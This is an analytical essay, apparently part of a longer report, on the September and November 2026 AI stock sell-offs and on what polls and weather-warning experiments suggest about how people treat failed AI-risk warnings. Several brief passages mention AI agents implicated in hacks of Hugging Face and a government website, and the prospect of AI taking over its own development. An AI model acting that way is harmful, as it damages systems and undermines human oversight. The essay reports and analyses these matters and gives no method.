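On Monday, September 14, AI shares fell around the world. Nvidia lost 3.4 per cent, and SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI business, lost 2 per cent. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 per cent. But in the wider American market, the Nasdaq fell only 0.6 per cent, and most companies in the S&P 500 rose (Choe 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*).

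That morning the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell dropped by 5 to 6 per cent, while the hyperscalers Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explains that if AI progress slows, the hyperscalers can stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they have.

Suppose a hyperscaler's operations generate $150 billion in cash a year and it spends $160 billion on new data centres. Its free cash flow is minus $10 billion. If it cuts that spending to $60 billion, its free cash flow rises to $90 billion, and its suppliers lose $100 billion of sales.

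Some software companies gained even more, with Autodesk up 7.8 per cent and Intuit up 5.5 per cent. Their shares had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI-powered competitors would undercut them. Investors apparently saw AI as a real threat to these businesses and a slowdown as a reprieve, which makes it unlikely that they had stopped believing in the technology.

There was other news besides the slowdown. Choe also reports that oil had passed $105 a barrel because of the war with Iran, and that the yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly reached 5 per cent. Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Altman had also said OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. That meant SoftBank would have to wait longer for its money, which may explain why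 its shares fell so much further than Nvidia's.

Luria doubted that a slowdown would happen, because no company had announced that it would stop training models. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and others to use any delay at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and noted that Chinese companies were not slowing down. If most investors were this sceptical, the price changes reflected only a modest chance of a real slowdown.

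### Were the warnings a sales pitch?

The fall in AI shares is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that the warnings advertise the industry as a whole. Amodei's essay combined a warning with a proposal to slow down, and the proposal alone was a good reason to sell chipmakers' shares. Someone like Serazio could still argue that a warning without such a proposal would help to sell AI.

A better test would be the three trading days between Coxon's announcement and Amodei's essay, when investors had heard an insider's alarming warning but no chief executive had offered to slow down. Choe says AI shares had been under pressure for a while because of worries that prices had risen too far. If the warning had been a successful sales pitch, it should have eased that pressure, although the worries could have hidden a small effect.

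The essay may also have helped Anthropic while hurting Nvidia. Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading on September 14, so no market price shows how investors thought the essay affected its value. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares by describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

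The leading company has the least to lose from a general slowdown. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and both halve their speed, the rival needs six months to reach Anthropic's current level. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up their commercial advantage.

Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He doesn't conclude that the dangers are invented, and he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes them worse. His objection is better than the accusation of hype because it would be just as strong if everything in the essay were true.

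The theory fits the other speakers less well. Altman endorsed a slowdown on the same weekend that he postponed OpenAI's share sale, when he had less reason to promote the company to investors. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares in order to leave, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, so he wasn't trying to raise the price of shares he owned. He gave them up about ten weeks before the company raised more than $93 billion in the largest share offering in history.

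Investors bought shares in that offering two months after Amodei said that AI might soon be able to take over the internet, so his warnings evidently didn't deter them. They may have bought because of the warnings, or because Anthropic was growing fast and had the best models, so the offering doesn't show whether the warnings are good for business.

### The White House changes its answer

President Trump at first rejected the executives' request. He said he was worried about losing America's lead over China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and Congress was divided. Calling the concerns self-serving is a version of the charge that warnings are a sales pitch. Officials were making that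 charge without a bust, two months before the November sell-off.

About two weeks later Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, and that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. That month the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

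A voluntary accord may achieve little, and it is much less than Amodei had asked for. But the people who warned about AI had more influence in Washington at the end of September than a year earlier, when Sriram Krishnan was calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

Share prices had little to do with it. The September fall soon reversed. Nvidia reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October, and later that month the Nasdaq set a record about 5 per cent above its September 14 level.

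### The votes on data centres

The midterm elections took place on November 3. The next day the Dow Jones index rose 3 per cent, its best performance after a midterm since 1982. On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent, its worst day since President Trump's tariff announcement of April 2025. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent, which left it 11.9 per cent below its October record.

Shares in AMD fell 17.3 per cent. Those in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 9.8 per cent, and those in GE Vernova, which makes power equipment for data centres, fell 7.5 per cent. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to midterm voters' earlier support for limits on data centres.

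The connection is plausible, because the losses were heaviest among companies that supply data centres. But the timing is awkward, because the votes could have been the cause only if investors took a day to react or the results were slow to arrive. Rising interest rates are a worse explanation for that day, since the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.90 to 4.84 per cent. The day's economic news was also fairly good.

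Voters who oppose a data centre may have no view about superintelligence. Croucher cites research showing that data centres push up electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. A limit on building them is bad for chip sellers, but it isn't evidence that models have stopped improving. It could still lengthen timelines a little if companies couldn't build enough data centres elsewhere.

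Leicht predicted that a bust would encourage populist attacks on AI companies, but the popular backlash in these votes came before share prices fell and may have helped to cause the fall. If politicians attack the companies more fiercely in 2027, the fall won't necessarily be the reason.

### The worst week since 2020

The next shock began on November 17, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the AI sell-off accelerated that day. Anthropic began trading two days later. By the end of the week the Nasdaq had fallen 10 per cent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies had lost more than $4 trillion in value.

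The table compares the three falls. The September figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are from morning trading.

| | September 14 | November 5 | Week of November 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | −0.6% | −5.5% | −10% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −9.3% | −23% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | −2% to −4% | −10.3% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | −2% to −4% | −7.5% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −2% to −4% | −12.6% |
| Amazon | −1.6% | −2% to −4% | −7.4% |

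In September, investors favoured companies that could save money by building less, but in November they sold shares in those companies too. The economist Dean Baker, who had long argued that AI was in a bubble, had thought the hyperscalers might escape serious harm because cancelling their data centres would probably benefit them. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, admits that Google's losses count against this view. Investors were worried about something other than an expected cut in spending.

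Nvidia's troubles explain part of it. The company's board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and the shares rose 30 per cent that day, almost exactly reversing their earlier 23 per cent fall. Baker considered the scandal the least of Nvidia's problems, behind lost sales to China and closer scrutiny of its financing deals, but the size of the rebound suggests that investors cared a great deal about who ran the company.

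Even so, Croucher is right that one company's crisis can't explain the whole week. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion since its peak of about $5.7 trillion, so it ended the week worth at most $3.2 trillion. Because it fell 23 per cent that week, it must have started at a little over $4 trillion and lost a little under $1 trillion, about a quarter of the Nasdaq companies' combined loss.

Expensive borrowing explains some of the rest. Ten-year yields were close to 5 per cent, and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates. Oracle, for example, is building AI data centres without the hugely profitable other businesses that its larger rivals can use to pay for theirs. By November 23 its bonds had yields typical of risky "junk" debt, and its shares had lost 48 per cent since the start of the year. Anthropic's enormous share sale added to the strain by testing how much investors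 would pay for AI while borrowing was expensive. Dan Ives's list of causes also included the Democrats' success in the midterms and the backlash against data centres.

None of these causes was a disappointment about what AI could do. No company had released a model that disappointed people as much as GPT-5 had, and Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Micron, which makes memory chips, had already sold three-quarters of what it could produce in 2027. Investors may well have doubted that AI companies would ever earn enough to justify their valuations, but that is a doubt about profits rather than capabilities. On November 10, between the two sell-offs, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts because AI seemed to be progressing faster than the group had expected.

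So the fall should barely change anyone's timeline. Suppose someone gave transformative AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving within some period, and thought a fall like this had a 50 per cent chance of happening if the AI was going to arrive in that period and a 55 per cent chance if it wasn't. They should then lower their estimate to about 38 per cent.

The market had partly recovered by the last week of November, but not steadily. On November 24 Anthropic's shares dropped below their debut price of $80. On November 25 they gained 1 per cent, while Nvidia lost 3.8 per cent, Oracle 5 per cent and the Nasdaq 0.6 per cent. At the start of December, it was too early to call this a bust rather than a deep correction.

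### What people concluded about the warnings

Baker was delighted by the fall. He wrote that it would have been better if the bubble had burst a year earlier, but that bursting now was much better than growing for another year. He is a useful test case because someone with these views might be expected to dismiss talk of dangerous AI as part of the same hype.

In the same column, Baker told readers not to let the falling shares distract them from a lawsuit that California's attorney general had brought against OpenAI on November 16. The state accuses the company of developing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards, and points to the hacks of Hugging Face and an Australian government website. Baker compared OpenAI to a drunk driver who has had only minor accidents so far. He said he didn't know the law well enough to predict the outcome, but he took the danger seriously.

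Baker treated the price of AI shares and the danger of AI systems as separate questions, as the arguments for AI risk require. But he is only one commentator, and his column doesn't show how many people reasoned as he did or how many decided that the warnings were hype. Croucher's and Deutscher's articles don't mention the warnings. That is weak evidence that the link between share prices and the warnings wasn't obvious, since both were writing about markets.

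Leicht had advised advocates to go quiet after a bust, but in November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and slower progress overall. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable. These rules would restrict his own company, whose shares the public can now buy, so investors have a new reason to ask what his warnings will cost them.

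On November 12, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to try to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. Even if such warnings are a sales pitch, opponents can use them in court against the companies.

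The non-profits and California both sued after the sell-off of November 5 and before the worst of the next one. They had almost certainly started preparing their cases before prices fell, so the fall didn't prompt them to sue, but it didn't stop them either. By the end of November, neither case had established that a court would restrict AI development.

### Why the political effects may take until 2027

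In an August interview with ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht said that many policymakers in both parties were "still hiding" because they didn't know which way opinion was moving or what to propose. He expected them to wait for the midterms, study how much voters had cared about AI, and then decide that they couldn't go into another election having done nothing. If he is right, Congress's silence in November isn't evidence that the sell-off discredited anyone.

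Most of the other predictions about a bust haven't yet been properly tested. Models disappoint people in Piper's scenario, but they improved quickly in 2026. Chip orders were still growing, so there had been no crash in Remmelt's sense. Some of the donors Todd worried about have stakes in Anthropic, which was trading near its debut price in late November. A fall in their wealth might not affect grants for a year or more.

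Leicht's own prediction is easier to test, because some policymakers may have believed on November 20 that a bubble had burst, though the rebound three days later gave them a reason to wait.

The incidents involving AI agents make the effect of the sell-off even harder to see. If the fall in prices made some legislators doubt the warnings while the Hugging Face break-in made others believe them, support for regulation might stay the same, and an observer could wrongly conclude that prices had no effect. The reasons legislators give will be more informative than their votes. If AI shares are still low when Congress debates a bill in 2027, its opponents can cite the crash as proof that the danger was exaggerated, and observers can count how many do.

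## What opinion surveys show

Polls mostly don't show less concern about AI after bad news about it, which suggests that people don't take such news as a reason to ignore the warnings. On questions that American pollsters have repeated, concern held steady or rose in the year after GPT-5's disappointing launch, and it was widespread in the weeks after the September 2026 sell-off. Concern did fall on some questions between 2023 and 2025, possibly because of reports in late 2024 that AI progress was reaching a plateau. No national poll on the subject seems to have appeared between the much steeper sell-off of November 2026 and the start of December.

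### The same questions, year after year

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. The best series is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, and HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* compares the 2025 and 2026 results. Quinnipiac University (2026) also reports how many workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete.

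Two other questions have only two readings each. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports Reuters/Ipsos figures on how many people worry about the growing use of AI. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and MarketingProfs reports YouGov's results on the same subject from a year later.

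| Share of Americans who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Expect more harm than good in their daily lives (HotHardware) | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Are concerned about their own job, workers only (Quinnipiac University) | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |
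| Are worried about increased use of AI (The Star) | 68% | – | – | 73% |
| Are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov; MarketingProfs) | 43% | 36% | – | – |

Pew polled in August 2024, June 2025 and June 2026. The plateau reports and the DeepSeek sell-off came between the first two surveys, and GPT-5 and the bubble talk that followed came between the last two. Concern moved by only one or two points each time. The latest survey questioned 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the previous survey had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them would be 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points, so the latest two-point rise could be chance. Pew would have detected a lasting fall of five points, but it might have missed one that reversed within a few months, because it asks the question only about once a year.

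Quinnipiac found that the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, when it polled 1,397 adults. This increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5 persuaded the public to stop worrying.

Polls from the days after the launch don't suggest that people had dismissed AI either. YouGov (2025) questioned 1,128 adults from August 14 to 16, a week after GPT-5 came out, and 62 per cent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults that ended two days later, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently (Reuters, 2025). Neither poll has a comparable figure from just before the launch, so they can't rule out a small drop. But YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in what Americans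 expected AI to do to jobs and the economy, although talk of a bubble was common throughout those months.

### The dip before GPT-5

The best evidence that a disappointment reduced concern comes from YouGov polls about the possibility that AI will end the human race. In November 2023, 43 per cent of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov polled 1,110 adults between November 27 and December 3, 2024, just after reports that scaling was reaching its limits, and 36 per cent were concerned. Sampling error alone would not usually produce a seven-point difference in polls of this size.

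The timing fits Kelsey Piper's prediction that people would stop worrying when AI seemed to stall. However, the polls were a year apart, and concern could have fallen at any point between them. The 2023 figure may also have been unusually high, because OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman three days before that poll and AI was getting heavy news coverage. Probably few Americans had heard of Orion, the OpenAI model at the centre of the plateau reports.

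Gallup's measure also fell between 2023 and 2025, and workers' concern about their jobs fell slightly in Quinnipiac's polls, so people may have been getting used to chatbots. But by 2026 Gallup's figure was almost back to its 2023 level, and workers in Quinnipiac's poll were more concerned about their jobs than in 2023.

### After the warnings of September 2026

Polls from September 2026 show that a fall in AI shares can coincide with high and apparently growing concern about AI. Two days after the sell-off, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov polled again on September 18 to 21 and headlined the results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These polls can't separate the effect of falling share prices from the effect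 of the warnings, because both were in the news in the same week.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About half of them were very concerned. Yet 53 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People evidently treat these as different questions, so a poll about daily life could miss a change in how people feel about catastrophe.

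Concern also rose unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups had seen the same share prices and the same models, so a more likely explanation for the difference is that people take cues from politicians they trust, and President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown. If so, what party leaders say about a bust could affect public opinion more than the bust itself.

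The November sell-off would be a better test, because it was far larger and no chief executive's call for a slowdown had triggered it. Pollsters have good baselines for it. Besides the September polls, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 adults its core AI questions in February and March 2026, and a similar number in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

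### Do Americans think AI is a bubble?

Survey results on the AI boom depend heavily on the question asked. Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 adults surveyed between December 22, 2025 and January 5, 2026, 74 per cent expected the boom to continue in 2026 and 15 per cent expected a crash. Six weeks later, 54 per cent of respondents to a YouGov survey said companies were investing too much in AI, 22 per cent said the right amount and 4 per cent said too little.

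These results are compatible, because someone can think companies are wasting money and still expect them to keep spending for another year. A person may also say "too much" because they dislike AI, without having a view on whether it will be profitable.

A third poll is much less reliable. Wilkins (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble*, reports that 55 per cent of more than 4,100 respondents to a poll by the news platform Haystack News were "very concerned" about an AI bubble. Wilkins gives no sign that the sample was representative. People can also worry about a bubble without believing that there is one.

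### Do people who doubt the boom also doubt the danger?

No poll seems to compare people who think AI is a bubble with people who don't on how much they worry about catastrophe or support regulation. That comparison is needed to test whether the public treats overpriced shares as a sign that the warnings are hype.

Quinnipiac's September poll gives a partial answer. It found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. Those figures add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent must have held both views. Most people who distrusted the leaders were therefore also concerned about human survival, even though some of those leaders have warned about advanced AI.

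The same method works less well for investment, because the figures come from different months. If 54 per cent of Americans still thought in September that companies were investing too much, at least half of this group, or 27 per cent of Americans, were also concerned about human survival. The figures don't show whether the group was more or less concerned than other Americans. The totals would be the same if half of this group and all other Americans were concerned, or if all of this group and only 41 per cent of other Americans were.

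Other evidence suggests that people who are impressed by AI may fear it more. In a 2023 survey, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. In the late 2024 poll, concern was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36 per cent overall. Gallup found that fewer people said AI was worse than humans at driving or at giving financial or medical advice in 2026 than in 2023, but people were no more comfortable with AI.

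If believing in AI's abilities makes people more afraid of it, they could become less afraid if AI proves less capable than expected, as Piper predicts. A fall in share prices might not have the same effect, because people can see whether the tools still work. This is speculative because frequent AI users differ from other people in many ways, including age.

A survey of 2,000 adults may already allow a better test. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned it in the autumn of 2025. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers timelines, risks and governance, so the raw answers might show whether people who expect advanced AI later are less worried or less keen on regulation.

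### What people are concerned about

Most polls on AI, and much of the concern they measure, are about things other than catastrophe. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 65 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Even on possible dangers to humanity, Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

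A bust might ease fears about electricity bills if data centres are cancelled, but increase fears about jobs if AI companies lay off staff. Overall concern about AI could then stay the same even if many people had stopped believing the warnings about loss of control.

When people are asked how concerned they are about extinction, their answers depend on both how likely they think it is and how bad it would be. Someone who gives extinction a 2 per cent chance could reasonably be very concerned, and would probably still be if a bust cut their estimate to 1 per cent. Polls about concern may therefore fail to detect whether a bust has made people think extinction is less likely.

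Questions about likelihood produce much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, and 16 per cent chose AI. The three pollsters asked different questions, so the difference between YouGov's 16 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not show that fear of extinction more than quadrupled in about a year.

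The list of possible answers also affects poll results. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that in February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 16 per cent were not sure. In September, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 per cent in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone gave a definite answer. The two figures are nearly the same, but if Pew's unsure respondents are left out, its figure rises to 75 per cent and concern seems to have fallen by 11 points.

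### Support for regulation

Support for regulation has held up as well as concern has. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, when talk of a bubble was widespread, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

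Such large majorities partly reflect how easy it is to agree with a safety standard in a poll. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tried to make the choice harder when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Most of the questions paired a policy with the strongest objection to it, according to the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Repeating those questions after a bust would be more informative than asking people again whether they support safety standards.

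However, only 6 per cent of voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but did not name it. A bust could therefore weaken political support for AI safety without changing anyone's opinion of the risk, if it made AI an even lower priority for voters.

### Experts and policymakers

Polls of the public can't test Anton Leicht's main prediction, that advocates would lose the trust of policymakers, because elites and the public can hold very different views of AI. In Pew's surveys, 73 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 per cent of the public (The Next Web (2026)). But those experts aren't policymakers, and many of them know enough about AI not to judge it by share prices.

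Opinion inside the White House has already moved separately from public opinion. In August 2025 two White House advisers declared that the warnings had proved wrong, in a year when Quinnipiac recorded a sharp rise in the share of people expecting harm from AI. Officials later grew more worried because of the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which few voters would have known much about.

To find out whether a bust reduces advocates' access to policymakers, researchers would need to ask the same legislators and staff the same questions before and after it. The questions should cover how likely respondents think a loss of control over AI is and whose advice they seek, because a politician may keep supporting popular safety rules but stop taking calls from the people who proposed them.

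## Experiments on failed warnings and AI risk messages

Polls can show that concern about AI held up after bad news, but not what it would have been without that news. Experiments can show this, because researchers decide who receives the news and compare those people with others who don't. The closest experiments on failed warnings are about weather, where forecasters often warn of ice or storms that never come. In the laboratory, people take the next warning only slightly less seriously after a false alarm, and the effect is smaller when the warning includes a probability.

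### Salting the roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000. Before each decision they saw a temperature forecast, and most also saw a computer program's advice.

Someone who wants to lose as little as possible on average should take a precaution when

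P > C / L

where P is the probability of the bad event, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it prevents. Here C/L is one-fifth, so the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. Good advice therefore produces many false alarms. If the chance were 25 per cent every time the program advised salting, three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms, and a student would still save money by following all of them.

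The researchers varied how readily the program gave a warning. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the detailed results for 354 students, including a control group that got no advice. The compliance score compares how often students did what the program advised with how often the control group made the same choice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

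| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Warnings that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students had less trust in programs that gave more false alarms, a cry-wolf effect. But they were least likely to follow the one that gave the fewest, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Advisers who keep quiet to avoid false alarms can also lose influence by failing to warn of real dangers.

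Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than slightly reducing the false alarms. Among students whose program used the 20 per cent threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, though the difference in trust could be chance. Reducing false alarms from 64 to 60 per cent made no significant difference to compliance or trust. However, most warnings from every version of the program were false alarms, so the experiment can't show how people react when a usually reliable source makes one conspicuous mistake.

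### When the forecaster exaggerates

A larger experiment more closely matches the situation alleged by people who call AI warnings hype, because some of its forecasts were systematically exaggerated. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, paid 2,000 British residents to play a ten-season game. Players started each season with 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the weather turned extreme. After seeing a forecast, they stated how much they would pay for protection.

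One group of players got accurate forecasts, while another often saw a 60 to 85 per cent chance of extreme weather when the true chance was 15 to 40 per cent. Over nine seasons, the exaggerated-forecast group had false alarms 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the accurate-forecast group. Everyone then got an accurate forecast for the tenth season. Among players who received a warning that season, those who had previously seen accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points, compared with 305 for those who had seen exaggerated ones.

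That is a fall of 8 per cent, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The players who had seen exaggerated forecasts still offered more when the stated probability was higher. A third group, whose forecasts had often missed extreme weather, offered more than the group with accurate forecasts, whether or not they received a warning.

Real disasters may also make people less tolerant of failures to warn than of false alarms. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified, although no eruption followed. The failures to warn before eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

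These results are mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI, but the players had only a few pounds at stake, and they learned about the forecaster's errors only from the weather. After an AI bust, critics would publicize the forecasters' errors. First impressions may also be hard to correct. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who saw large forecast errors early continued to distrust the forecasts even after they improved.

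### Tornadoes

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and people who ignore a correct one can die. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

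This effect is much more serious than the laboratory studies suggest. But Simmons and Sutter inferred it from casualties and didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons that the figures don't capture. They also concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by issuing fewer warnings, because the harm from less notice would roughly cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms.

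For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. Where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18 per cent lower. Yet people had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65 per cent rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings had been false in most of the areas.

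Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the American South-East for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. The test may have missed a real effect, because on average nearly nine in ten warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, which left few counties with reliable warnings for comparison.

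*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports on a survey of 997 people on the Japanese island of Kyushu. People who believed flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, but their beliefs were unrelated to the actual record of false alarms. The effect on evacuation was weaker among people who had positive feelings about false alarms, such as being pleased or at ease. People who are glad of the extra time when AI disappoints, as Piper thought they should be, may also be more willing to listen to the next warning.

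The surveys' results conflict on whether false alarms change behaviour, but in all three, people misjudged how often warnings fail. If people also misjudge how often AI warnings fail, a good forecasting record may do little to protect an advocate from a general impression that the warnings were wrong.

Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm is. About 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen as predicted. Another 35 per cent described a warning with no basis, and some of this second group thought forecasters had lied. People who call AI warnings hype are also saying that the warnings have no basis. But in the tornado survey, people's definitions did not predict whether they had taken action.

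### Why probabilities help, and when reasons do

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how much it matters whether a warning is stated as a certainty or as a probability. A forecast that "the roads will freeze" is wrong if they don't, whereas a forecast of a 30 per cent chance implies that most such warnings will be followed by no ice. In the experiment, 240 American students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens.

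In the version most like a warning about AI, protection cost 75 tokens, so students usually took the risk unless they had a reason not to. When the computer only advised them to pay, they did so 62 per cent of the time. When it instead gave them a probability of loss that was high enough to justify paying, they paid 88 per cent of the time. When it gave both the advice and the probability, they paid 82 per cent of the time.

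False alarms explain part of the difference. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, which covers cheap and expensive protection, each additional false alarm cut a student's odds of following the next call to change course by about 5 per cent if the student saw probabilities and 9 per cent if the student saw only advice. All else equal, ten false alarms would cut the odds by about 42 per cent with probabilities and 61 per cent without them.

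Students were slightly more likely to carry on as usual when the computer advised it than when they had to work that out from the probability. In the expensive version, they took the risk 86 per cent of the time with the advice and 81 per cent with the probability. A critic who says AI is not dangerous may therefore have an advantage over one who says the danger is unlikely, at least until something goes wrong.

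In a second experiment, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them exactly how the computer compared costs with expected losses. This explanation had little effect on whether the students followed the computer's warnings, so it did not make up for leaving out the probability.

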